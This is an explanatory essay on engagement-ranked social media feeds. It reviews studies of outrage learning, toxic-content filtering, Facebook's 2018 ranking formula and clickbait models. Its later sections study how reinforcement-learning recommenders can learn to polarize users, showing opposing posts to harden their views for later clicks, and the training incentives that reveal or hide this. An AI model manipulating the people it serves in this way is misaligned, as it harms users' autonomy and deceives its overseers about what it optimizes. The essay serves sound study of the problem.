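Epstein and colleagues next looked at what people did with the posts they saw over the following 24 hours.

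| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts match people's values quite well. Replies hardly do, and for Democrats they lean slightly the other way, presumably because people also reply to argue. Stanford HAI's article about the study goes too far in stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That is at most true of replies, which made up only 6.8% of the engagement.

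Replies may still matter a great deal because Twitter's formula gave them 27 times the weight of likes in 2023. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the loop Nikita Bier described, in which angry replies bring more ragebait, affects Democrats most. If the loop is real, much of the problem comes from the kinds of engagement the company chose to reward. A feed ranked by predicted reposts would also be ranked by engagement, but it might look quite different.

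The evidence for the loop is thin, though. The researchers had 961 engagements with labelled posts, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the analysis of replies depends on about 65 engagements. The weight of 27 dates from a year and a half before the data were collected, and nobody outside the company knows what it was in autumn 2024. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

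In a second round of data, the correlation for amplified values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the algorithm was roughly neutral for Republicans both times. The gap between the parties could also arise because Democrats are more inclined to argue, or because X has more right-wing content for them to run into. Epstein mentioned both possibilities to 404 Media but declined to choose between them.

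A person's values also don't fully determine which posts that person wants. Someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to follow cricket. The mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found is a reason to suspect that people would judge another ranking better, but unlike Milli and colleagues, they didn't ask anyone to judge the posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring what users want. It reports that when users set up a feed around their own values, the order of posts was unrelated to the order in their engagement feed.

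### Are stated preferences a better standard?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that when users' stated preferences conflict with their behaviour, the stated preferences are right. Polls about feeds make that harder to believe, because the stated preferences also conflict with each other.

In YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Yet the Twitter users in the audit, who judged one post at a time without knowing which feed it came from, slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The poll and the audit involved different people in different years, but the same person could easily have both preferences. Answers to a question about feeds in general may reflect distrust of the company or annoyance at missing a friend's news, which a rating of a single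 post doesn't measure.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked people to rate each system separately in March 2023, 76% called chronological order a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both.

The heaviest users in the 2026 poll reversed the overall result, preferring algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) takes this as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. If so, the feed partly shapes their stated preferences, which makes those preferences a poor standard for judging it. An equally plausible explanation is that people who like algorithmic feeds spend more time on them. Age may also explain much of the difference. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older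 adults. The younger group also used social media more, with 43% spending at least five hours a day on it, compared with 13% of the older group.

People's answers also reflect concerns that have little to do with their own enjoyment. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants judged a feed as a whole, by the balance and diversity of its views, and some of their concerns were about what other people ought to see. Such answers may be a good reason to change a feed, but they are weak evidence that the people who gave them would enjoy the new feed more.

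People's answers to different survey questions about the same experience can favor different recommendations. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual wants and enjoyed them more, but felt that their time had been less well spent. A company that surveyed only enjoyment would therefore build a different feed from one that asked only whether time was well spent.

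In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what people want on reflection is what they really want. That seems right for a guest who keeps eating the chips but wishes somebody would move them. It is less obviously right for a cricket fan who enjoys an hour of shouting about umpires but tells a survey that the feed should have more serious journalism. Even a feed that served people's reflective values perfectly could be bad for everyone else. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything agreed with the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

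We can compare engagement with stated preferences, without deciding which self is real, by checking which better predicts what people do later, when they have had time to think. Stated preferences do fairly well on this test. In the study of ideal preferences, people who got what they actually wanted, rather than what they ideally wanted, were less willing to pay for the service and less inclined to use it again. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. These findings partly answer the economists' worry that stated preferences don't predict behaviour.

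Whether users stay is a crude test of how much they value a feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep coming back as long as the feed is worth anything to them, so a user with a utility of 1 returns as reliably as a user with a utility of 7.

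## How does engagement feedback teach people to produce outrage?

The audit of Twitter compared ways of choosing among posts that people had already written. But people can also see how much engagement their posts get, and this may affect what they write next. Suppose the cricket fan posts a careful account of a match and gets five likes, then posts that the umpire should be sacked and gets fifty. Even without knowing anything about ranking, the fan can conclude that outrage gets more likes.

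Ordinary users may pick up habits in this way from the likes and shares they receive. Publishers, campaign staff and professional video makers can also study their engagement numbers and plan around them. If either group learns to produce outrage, engagement ranking could do the kind of harm described in the side-effect claim even if the system has no strategy for changing people.

### Learning from likes

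In 2021, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues published the first strong evidence about ordinary users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained software on 26,000 tweets about public controversies to recognize moral outrage. This meant feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines flight.

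Brady and colleagues tested whether people on Twitter learn by reinforcement, much as the systems in Russell's standard model do. If they do, someone who gets more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet should express more outrage afterwards. The researchers compared how much outrage a person expressed each day with the feedback that person's outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their follower count, the outrage they had expressed over the past week, and the feedback other tweets had received.

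When feedback on outrage doubled, people expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. This is a small effect. Someone who normally writes four outraged tweets a week would write about one extra every ten weeks, and only if the feedback stayed at the higher level. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already done most of their learning, so the average may understate the effect on new users. Brady and colleagues point out that political leaders can get far more than double their usual feedback.

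People also seemed to learn from what they read. Those whose contacts had more extreme politics expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own politics, and they responded less to likes. Brady and colleagues think these people had already learned from their feeds what was normal in their circle. But angry people may also choose to connect with other angry people, and tweet histories alone can't separate the two explanations.

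The researchers therefore ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants read 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Either nine of the tweets expressed outrage or none did. Then, in each of 30 rounds, participants chose one of two political tweets to post and saw how many likes it got. In the first experiment, tweets expressing outrage earned more likes. Participants who had read the outraged feed favoured outrage by about five to one in the first round, before they had received any likes, while the others favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Both groups then chose outrage more often as they received likes.

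In the second experiment, participants earned likes for whichever kind of tweet was normal in their network, which for half of them was neutral tweets. These participants learned to post neutral tweets at least as readily as the others learned to post outrage. People will apparently learn to post whatever earns likes, and on Twitter outrage earns a lot of them. The experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than the tweet histories, but the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, and not everyone on Twitter cares about likes.

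Ranking an angry post higher in the feed brings it more likes, which gives its author more reason to write another. A chronological feed would weaken this loop but not remove it, because posts would still get likes.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression* measured only what people wrote, not what they felt. In a follow-up, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote their tweets. Readers thought the users had been more outraged than the users reported. Learning to write angrily for likes would produce this gap, but readers might misjudge short messages even without such learning.

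*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) found no such loop in 110 million messages from Parler, a network popular with the American right. Upvotes on a hateful post didn't predict whether the person's next post would be toxic, and people whose hateful comments got more upvotes were very slightly less likely to follow them with a toxic comment. Hate speech isn't the same as moral outrage, and Parler users may already know the norm and learn little from upvotes. Even so, the effect found on Twitter doesn't extend to every kind of hostility on every network.

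### Hiding the toxic posts

If people learn from what they read, a less toxic feed should make them write more politely. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, tested this on three social media platforms. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install an extension in their desktop browsers. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen half of the participants for six weeks. It hid anything its software estimated that at least three in ten people would call toxic. This was only about 7% of what these participants would have seen, but hiding it reduced the average toxicity of their feeds and comment sections by 73%.

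| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time on the site | −9.2% | No significant change | −6.8% |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | No significant change |

The platforms kept offering both groups equally toxic material, so a change in the ranking doesn't explain why participants began to write more politely. The simplest explanation is that people can't reply angrily to insults they haven't seen, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop this accounts for. Participants might also have become less used to toxicity, though in a final survey they rated seven toxic posts much as the control group did. Whatever the mechanism, seeing toxic posts seems to lead people to write more of them.

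The experiment also shows why a company might hesitate to hide them. Participants saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook. They spent roughly two fewer minutes a day on the three treated platforms and 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. If only one company cleans up its feed, it may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. Yet people seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. They did not seem to want more for posts that merely contained swearing, which they found more entertaining than the clean versions. Hateful posts may therefore get people's attention without making them better off.

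### What Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded

The best-documented case of professionals responding to a ranking change involves Facebook's News Feed. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would encourage interaction with friends and family instead of passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of internal documents, found two motives for the change. The company had research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being, and it was worried because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 for reasons its staff never worked out.

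Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, whether the comment was furious or kind. Multipliers adjusted these points according to how close the people were. Ignoring the multipliers, a holiday photograph with 60 likes and two significant comments would score 120, while a post that starts a quarrel and gets 10 likes and 20 significant comments would score 610.

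That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

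Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had found that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works." The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policies to do better on Facebook.

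These reports are not proof. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, which gave Peretti a reason to blame the algorithm, and the Polish figure is a party's own guess. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain the rise. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and "angry" reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but said this might have happened without it.

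The reports are still hard to dismiss. Parties in several countries described the same incentive and admitted to behaviour that makes them look bad. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the change had amplified angry voices, mainly because it gave so much weight to reshares. In surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Facebook took years to respond. One part of its formula boosted posts that were likely to collect comments and shares as users reshared them in a chain. In spring 2020 the company reduced this boost for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions.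 In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

Zuckerberg had expected the 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and it did, so the company was not simply maximizing attention. Comments may have been a reasonable sign of friendship while most people commented on their friends' news, but they became less reliable once publishers and political parties started writing posts to attract them. Facebook's staff noticed this within months, but executives decided to keep the formula.

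### Why better videos may have worse titles

The Facebook story suggests that creators will replace good material with tricks. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, reach a less obvious conclusion with a model from game theory. Creators compete for one recommendation, and each chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g. Gaming means tricks that raise engagement but make the viewer worse off, such as a sensational title. With convenient numbers, a simple version of the model is

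engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + 0.1g

value to the viewer = 1 + q − g

Gaming therefore costs a creator a tenth as much as quality. Viewers won't watch a video whose value to them is below zero. The platform recommends the most engaging video that they will watch, and that video's creator earns 1.

Suppose one creator makes honest cricket highlights with q = 0.5 and g = 0. The video has an engagement of 0.5, costs 0.5 to make and is worth 1.5 to the viewer. A rival spends nothing on quality and sets g = 1. The rival's video has an engagement of 1, costs 0.1 to make and is worth nothing to the viewer, who is only just willing to watch it. The platform recommends the rival's video.

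The first creator can win the recommendation back by keeping q = 0.5 and raising g to 1.5. Engagement is now 2 and the cost is 0.65, but the value to the viewer has dropped to zero. If the rival only added more gaming, viewers would leave, so the rival has to improve the video as well. This is why Immorlica and colleagues predict that videos with more gaming will also tend to have higher quality. Viewers don't benefit from the extra quality, because creators use it to add more gaming without losing them. Viewers would do better if the platform chose at random, because creators would then have no reason to spend anything and would make basic videos worth 1 to viewers.

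Making gaming more expensive can also backfire. No creator will spend more than 1, because a recommendation is worth only 1. If gaming costs 0.1 per unit, a creator who spends the full amount can make a video with quality q = 0.82 and gaming g = 1.82. If gaming costs 0.5 per unit, the same spending produces only q = 0.33 and g = 1.33. The viewer gets less clickbait but a worse video, and the value is zero in both cases.

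Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in survey data from the Twitter audit, using the tweet author's anger as a measure of gaming and likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than the rest.

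The model also leaves out clickbait that fools people, because its viewers can judge a video before they watch it. Its main use is to show that a platform can't predict the effects of a ranking rule by testing it on existing videos. Ranking a fixed set of videos by engagement gets the most engagement by definition, but once creators respond to the ranking, the platform can end up with less engagement than if it had ranked by quality.

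### What experiments on individuals miss

Experiments that give some users a different feed have the same problem. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have focused on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, and people who post learn which ones spread. Over time this changes what is available to read, just as the success of clickbait changed newspaper headlines.

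Suppose engagement ranking has led people to write more hostile posts, raising their share of all posts from 10% to 20%. Researchers then move some users to a chronological feed, where 20% of posts are hostile, and leave the others with a ranked feed, where 25% are. The experiment can detect only the effect of that 5-point difference, although ranking has raised the ranked group's exposure by 15 points, from 10% to 25%. Running the experiment for longer wouldn't help much, because moving a few thousand users to a different feed gives publishers no reason to write differently.

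The effect on supply could be large because a small group writes most political posts. In *The Funhouse Mirror* (Sustainable Media Center, 2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel says that about 10% of US accounts produce 97% of political posts. If these posters change their style, almost everyone's feed changes too. Van Bavel adds that people can now make a living from volatile and misleading posts on X, which pays for engagement.

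If Clementson is right, experiments could find little persuasion even if ranking does serious harm. But that also makes the claim of harm harder to test, because finding no effect is only weak evidence against it. Researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities at once and compare what people there write with what people write elsewhere. The toxic-content experiment gives some reason to expect an effect. Its participants wrote less toxic posts, and their friends, who didn't have the extension, presumably read them. The experiment didn't measure whether the friends became more polite too.

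### Would outrage spread without ranking?

In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. Perhaps people spread outrage because they like it and would do so on any network that let them share posts.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tried to test this by simulating a network of 500 users. A language model played each user, with a profile drawn from a US election survey, and decided what to post, what to repost and whom to follow. The users mostly followed members of their own party, and the top 10% had at least three quarters of all followers. Users with more partisan profiles had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these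 problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, because people repost what they react to and then follow those whose posts they see.

The basic version of their network still had a simple form of engagement ranking, because half of each user's timeline came from widely reposted posts by strangers. The version that replaced these popular posts with the newest ones is a better test. It spread attention much more evenly, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the rest.

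That result supports their view, but only to the extent that language models behave like people. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five basic runs the correlation was 0.01. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that the polarization in such simulations depends on how researchers construct the users' personas. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that language models have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour, which is a serious limitation in a study of outrage. The simulation also has no publishers or political parties whose income or votes depend on reach. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point.

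Ranking matters more in other simulations. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which simulated 13,835 users, moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news did. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compared networks built like Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, and found that the effect of ranking depends on the type of network. A result from one simulated network may therefore not apply to the others.

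Studies of real users suggest that ranking and user demand both affect how toxic material spreads. Bluesky users saw less contentious material with a chronological feed than with an engagement-ranked one, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced some users' ranked feeds with randomly chosen posts. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their use of the platform fell by 35%, so they may have seen fewer toxic posts largely because they saw fewer posts. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some users want this material and will share it whenever they find it.

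Older media are perhaps the best evidence that people can learn to produce outrage without an algorithm. American talk radio and cable news made money from it long before social media feeds existed. But broadcasters still got feedback from audience ratings, and hosts who drew large audiences kept their programmes. Their success suggests that people who compete for attention will learn to produce outrage if it draws an audience, whether a recommender system or a programme director rewards them. Social media gives anyone who posts feedback within minutes, so they can try again the same day.

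## Why would a click-maximizing system change its users?

Likes and rankings can reward outrage even if no system has learned to change people. A system learns to do that only if training favours some recommendations because of how they change the user. Simple arithmetic shows when changing users would lead to more clicks.

### Thirty recommendations

Suppose a feed shows one post at a time to a user with firm political views. The user clicks agreeable posts with probability 0.4 and opposing posts with probability 0.1. Each opposing post also hardens the user's views, which raises the probability of clicking later agreeable posts by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.75. Most of these numbers come from a simulated user in Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, though in their model the probability rises by a percentage rather than a fixed step.

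Over 30 recommendations, a feed that shows only agreeable posts can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. A feed that opens with seven opposing posts does badly at first, but then has a user at the maximum:

7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95

Each opposing post costs 0.3 of a click at once and adds 0.05 to every agreeable post that follows. If training scores N recommendations together, a single opposing post at the start pays when

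0.05 × (N − 1) > 0.3

which means that N must be more than seven. A system that scores only the next click compares 0.4 with 0.1 and never shows the opposing post, however easy the user is to change.

Now suppose each opposing post moves the user by only 0.005. Over 30 recommendations, the first one can add at most 29 × 0.005 = 0.145 clicks, less than the 0.3 lost by showing it, so shaping the user never increases total clicks. Over 1,000 recommendations, however, 70 opposing posts followed by 930 agreeable ones bring 704.5 clicks, compared with 400 for a feed that leaves the user alone. This supports Russell's point that small nudges can add up over hundreds of recommendations a day, but it assumes that the nudges last. If the effect of each post wore off after 50 further recommendations, it would add at most 0.25 clicks, still less than the 0.3 lost, so shaping the user would not increase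 total clicks over any number of recommendations.

So the system must be able to influence the user, and training must count enough of the later clicks to make up for the early loss. The effect must also be detectable in noisy data. Suppose users who have just seen one opposing post are more likely to click the next agreeable post than users who haven't. A difference between 40% and 45% would be twice its standard error with about 800 users in each group. A difference between 40% and 40.5% would require about 77,000 in each group.

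Large platforms have that many users, but they also have millions of different posts, and people's tastes change for reasons unrelated to the feed. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, identify two obstacles to long-horizon learning in such settings. A single choice makes little difference to the long-run total, and the system has to estimate a user's hidden state, often wrongly. Their solution, as *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes it, is to group choices over time, repeating an action for several steps so that its effect builds up. Seven weak opposing posts in a row would move the user by 0.035, and about 1,600 users in each group would be enough to detect that shift. The Google researchers developed the method to improve long-term recommendation, but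 it would also make it easier for a system to learn to shape its users.

A system can't learn any of this unless it sometimes shows several opposing posts in a row, and a feed that always picks the post most likely to be clicked would rarely do that.

### Drawing the incentive

Researchers can look for such an incentive before anyone trains a system, by drawing a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a network of arrows from causes to effects, in which some points are the system's decisions, some are the rewards it maximizes, and the rest are other facts about the world. A system may have an *instrumental control incentive* over some fact if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that fact to a reward. For a feed, one such chain is

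choice of posts → user's opinions → clicks

and so the diagram allows an incentive to control the user's opinions. If training counts only the click on the current post, any later effect on opinions leads to no reward and the chain is broken.

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the method to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a point for tastes that the system can't observe, with arrows to it from each recommendation and from it to later clicks. The system doesn't need to represent those tastes to get more clicks by changing them, because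 it can learn from click history alone which sequences of posts lead to more clicks.

The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. It looks the same whether an opposing post moves the user by 0.05 or by 0.005, although shaping the user increases total clicks over 30 recommendations in only one of those cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives.

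Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish between whether a system could learn to tamper with users and whether it has. They call tampering *learnable* if influencing users' tastes would raise the system's reward. A system *exploits* it only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on tastes.

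In that imaginary world, training would not lead a feed to show an opposing post with a 0.1 chance of a click, so the seven opposing posts count as exploitation. Suppose instead that the feed showed extreme posts from the user's own side, which get a click half the time and also harden the user's views. Training would have led the feed to show those posts in either world, so only the drift claim is true of this feed, even though the user still becomes more partisan. The definition makes precise the question from the Effective Altruism Forum thread of whether the effect on users helps explain what training produced.

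*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, most trained recommenders aren't agents, because they keep following the rules they have learned. A recommender together with its training process can be an agent, because training would have produced different rules if people had responded differently.

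### Does myopic training remove the incentive?

Scoring only the next click is a complete solution in the toy case, but it doesn't prevent drift, as the feed with extreme posts shows. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues also warn that myopic recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

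Myopic training may not reliably prevent strategic behavior. Shaping the user would still produce extra clicks, and the training only keeps the system from finding them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive *hidden* and tests whether changing the training method would reveal it.

One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

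| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating reduces the immediate reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the reward on the next move, much as showing an opposing post loses a click now and brings more later. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should always defect. Defecting is therefore the behaviour the designers want in this test, and cooperation is a sign that the learner has begun to give up immediate reward for later reward.

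Ordinary myopic learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners at once, compares them at intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate rewards, but in large populations the learners often cooperated. A learner that happens to cooperate is better off by the next comparison, so the outer loop copies it. The same thing happened in a prediction task, where a bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict later.

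An outer loop can reveal the incentive even without looking further ahead. Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it compared the learners after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, and so is receiving the benefit. A similar correlation misled Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without an outer loop and with a discount factor of zero. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only with a specially chosen starting position and one invented memory. Without them, it always learned to defect.

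The researchers also built a simple simulation of a news recommender, in which users become more interested in whatever topic they see and visit more often if they like what they get. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. The simulation has some drift built in, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased it.

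Part of that change came from some kinds of users visiting more and others less. A system scored on accuracy can raise its score by losing people who are hard to predict, without changing anybody's mind. This wouldn't work as well for a system scored on total clicks, because it would lose the clicks of everyone who left.

The A/B tests that companies run on their feeds are also a kind of outer loop. In the toy case, a version that happened to open with two opposing posts would win such a test, with 14.2 clicks over 30 recommendations instead of 12. But a company usually compares only a few versions at a time, and the effect in Krueger and colleagues' game was strongest with large populations and frequent comparisons. Their experiments show that a company can't rule out the strategy claim just by pointing out that its models predict immediate responses, but not how much pressure ordinary product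 testing creates.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from its investment. This mostly worked in the game and the prediction task. It had little effect on drift in the news simulation, because by then the copies had different users, and a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next.

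### Could training ignore the gain from changing people?

A company may have good reasons to want long-horizon training, such as recommending a series that a viewer will enjoy for weeks. It would then need to remove the incentive to change tastes without making the system myopic. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, instead of for real clicks. Hardening the user's views would then earn the system no extra reward, because the tastes in the model don't change.

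The difficulty is in the model's training data. If engineers train the model on ordinary click records, it may learn that people who have just seen seven opposing posts click on agreeable ones 75% of the time. It will then predict those extra clicks, and the system will again earn a reward for showing the opposing posts. Everitt and colleagues foresaw this and suggested predicting the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. But Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that the same diagram fits both versions of the model, so the diagram can't show whether the incentive is gone. They conclude that the method is reliable only if the workings of one part of the diagram, such as the click model, don't depend on the workings of another, such as how people respond to posts. They say this casts doubt on several uses of the method, including Kasirzadeh and Evans's.

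Farquhar, Carey and Everitt offer a more general remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective counts all the rewards an action brings except those that come through its effect on the delicate part.

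Their example is a robot fetching ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizer pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A robot with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever the robot does, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, because it responds to changes but has no reason to cause them.

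For the toy feed, this means scoring every plan as if the user will keep clicking agreeable posts with probability 0.4. The plan with seven opposing posts then scores 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9, so the system chooses the plan that leaves the user unchanged, which scores 12. If the user becomes more partisan for some other reason, the next calculation can use the new probability. The company gets a third fewer clicks than the 17.95 it could have had.

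A system with no incentive to change its users can still change them. In Krueger's news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests with no real loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The remedy makes people safe only if their tastes are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides. But they also consider the possibility that the content a person finds most interesting would radicalize them, and a path-specific objective would not stop a feed from showing it.

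The score is also hard to calculate. It depends on how a user would respond after 20 recommendations if those recommendations had not changed the user's tastes, and no experiment can produce such a user. Engineers would have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how people change. They would also need a correct diagram and a way to measure beliefs, and someone would have to decide which parts of a person are delicate.

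Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that causal analysis can't distinguish the changes people welcome from those they don't. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A system that isn't rewarded for changing tastes has no incentive to help with that. They propose that recommenders learn which preferences people want to have, and perhaps ask before changing them. They concede that a recommender might then change those higher-level preferences instead, and that nobody knows how easy that would be.

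## What do simulations of preference manipulation show?

The toy feed shows that polarizing a user can increase engagement, but not that a learning algorithm would discover this from clicks alone. Researchers have tested that on simulated users.

### Five readers and three news sources

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a recommender that offers a reader one political article at a time, 30 times in a row. Each article comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and the recommender earns one point per click. It practises on five simulated readers, who start with these chances of clicking:

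| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The recommender has no access to these numbers, only to counts of how many articles it has offered from each source and how many of them the reader has clicked. No article changes how likely the centrist is to click. As in the toy feed, each opposing article makes a partisan reader more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

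Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. With left-wing readers, it learned to show left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the series, which revealed what kind of reader it had. In the next quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles. The readers seldom clicked on these, but became more partisan. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles and got many more clicks than it could have at the start. With right-wing readers, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped.

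This is a small-scale example of the strategy claim, and it came from rewarding only clicks. The same strategy appeared with partisan readers who were not in the training, and again each time the researchers retrained the system. The centrist is a useful check because opposing articles bring no later gain with this reader, and the recommender offered what the centrist already liked.

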